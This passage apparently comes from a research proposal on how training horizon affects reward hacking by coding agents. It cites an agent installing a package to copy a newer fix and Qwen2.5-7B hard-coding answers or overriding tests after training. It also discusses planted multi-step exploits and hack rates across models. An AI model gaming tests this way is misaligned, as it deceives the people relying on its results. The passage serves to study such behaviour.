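Real loopholes have no practice mode. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) studies how agents recover known fixes in software-repair environments. *MiMo-V2.6* describes an agent that installed a particular version of a software package to inspect the source code for a newer fix. This kind of hack has two steps under the definition used here, because the agent must both install a package and copy code from it, and neither action alone would pass the tests.

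However, those steps can be consecutive, whereas the planted ones are 12 steps apart. A six-step horizon would cover both halves of the natural hack and could reinforce it. The experiment might then show that short horizons prevent hacks whose steps are far apart, even if most natural hacks have steps too close together for this to matter. The exploit records in *Terminal Wrench* could show how far apart the necessary steps usually are, and the team could use the same spacing in the puzzles.

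The main comparison still needs planted exploits, because the number of opportunities to hack can't be held fixed with natural ones. There is also some evidence that hacking learned in an artificial environment carries over to other tasks. After Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on Countdown-Code, 38% of its solutions that passed the visible tests on HumanEval, an ordinary coding benchmark, were hacks, compared with 3% before training. The hack changed from overriding the test to hard-coding answers.

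### Small models may not resemble large ones

Even models of similar size can respond very differently to the same seeding. Llama 3.1 8B hardly hacked at all, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked almost every time. A result from one model might therefore reflect the model's earlier training more than the task horizon.

Repeating the full experiment for each model would be expensive, but two arms with ten runs each would test whether a large gap also appears in a second model family. *It's Just a Small Weapon* shows that multi-turn training is feasible with a 20-billion-parameter model. Larger models may also plan hacks that their training never rewarded, as Ngo feared. In that case, as models grew, hacking would rise in the short-horizon arms and the gap would shrink. The trend across two or three model sizes would be more informative than the gap at any one size.

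### Well-behaved models may stay near zero

Models with extensive safety training may rarely hack in any condition, as was true of the two newest Claude models in Thaman's benchmark. Distinguishing a rate of 0.5% from one of 1.8% takes about 1,050 attempts per group, which would cost between $5,000 and $53,000 at Thaman's prices.

Finding no hacking in any of the eight arms would not show that the horizon makes no difference, so under the rule this result leaves the question open. The team can make this result less likely by starting from a model without extensive safety training, or by making the puzzles harder in every arm. Starting from such a model shows what long-horizon training can teach, but not whether later safety training would remove the two-step hack as easily as the single-step one. To find out, the team could give agents from both horizons the same safety training and then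 measure both hacks again.
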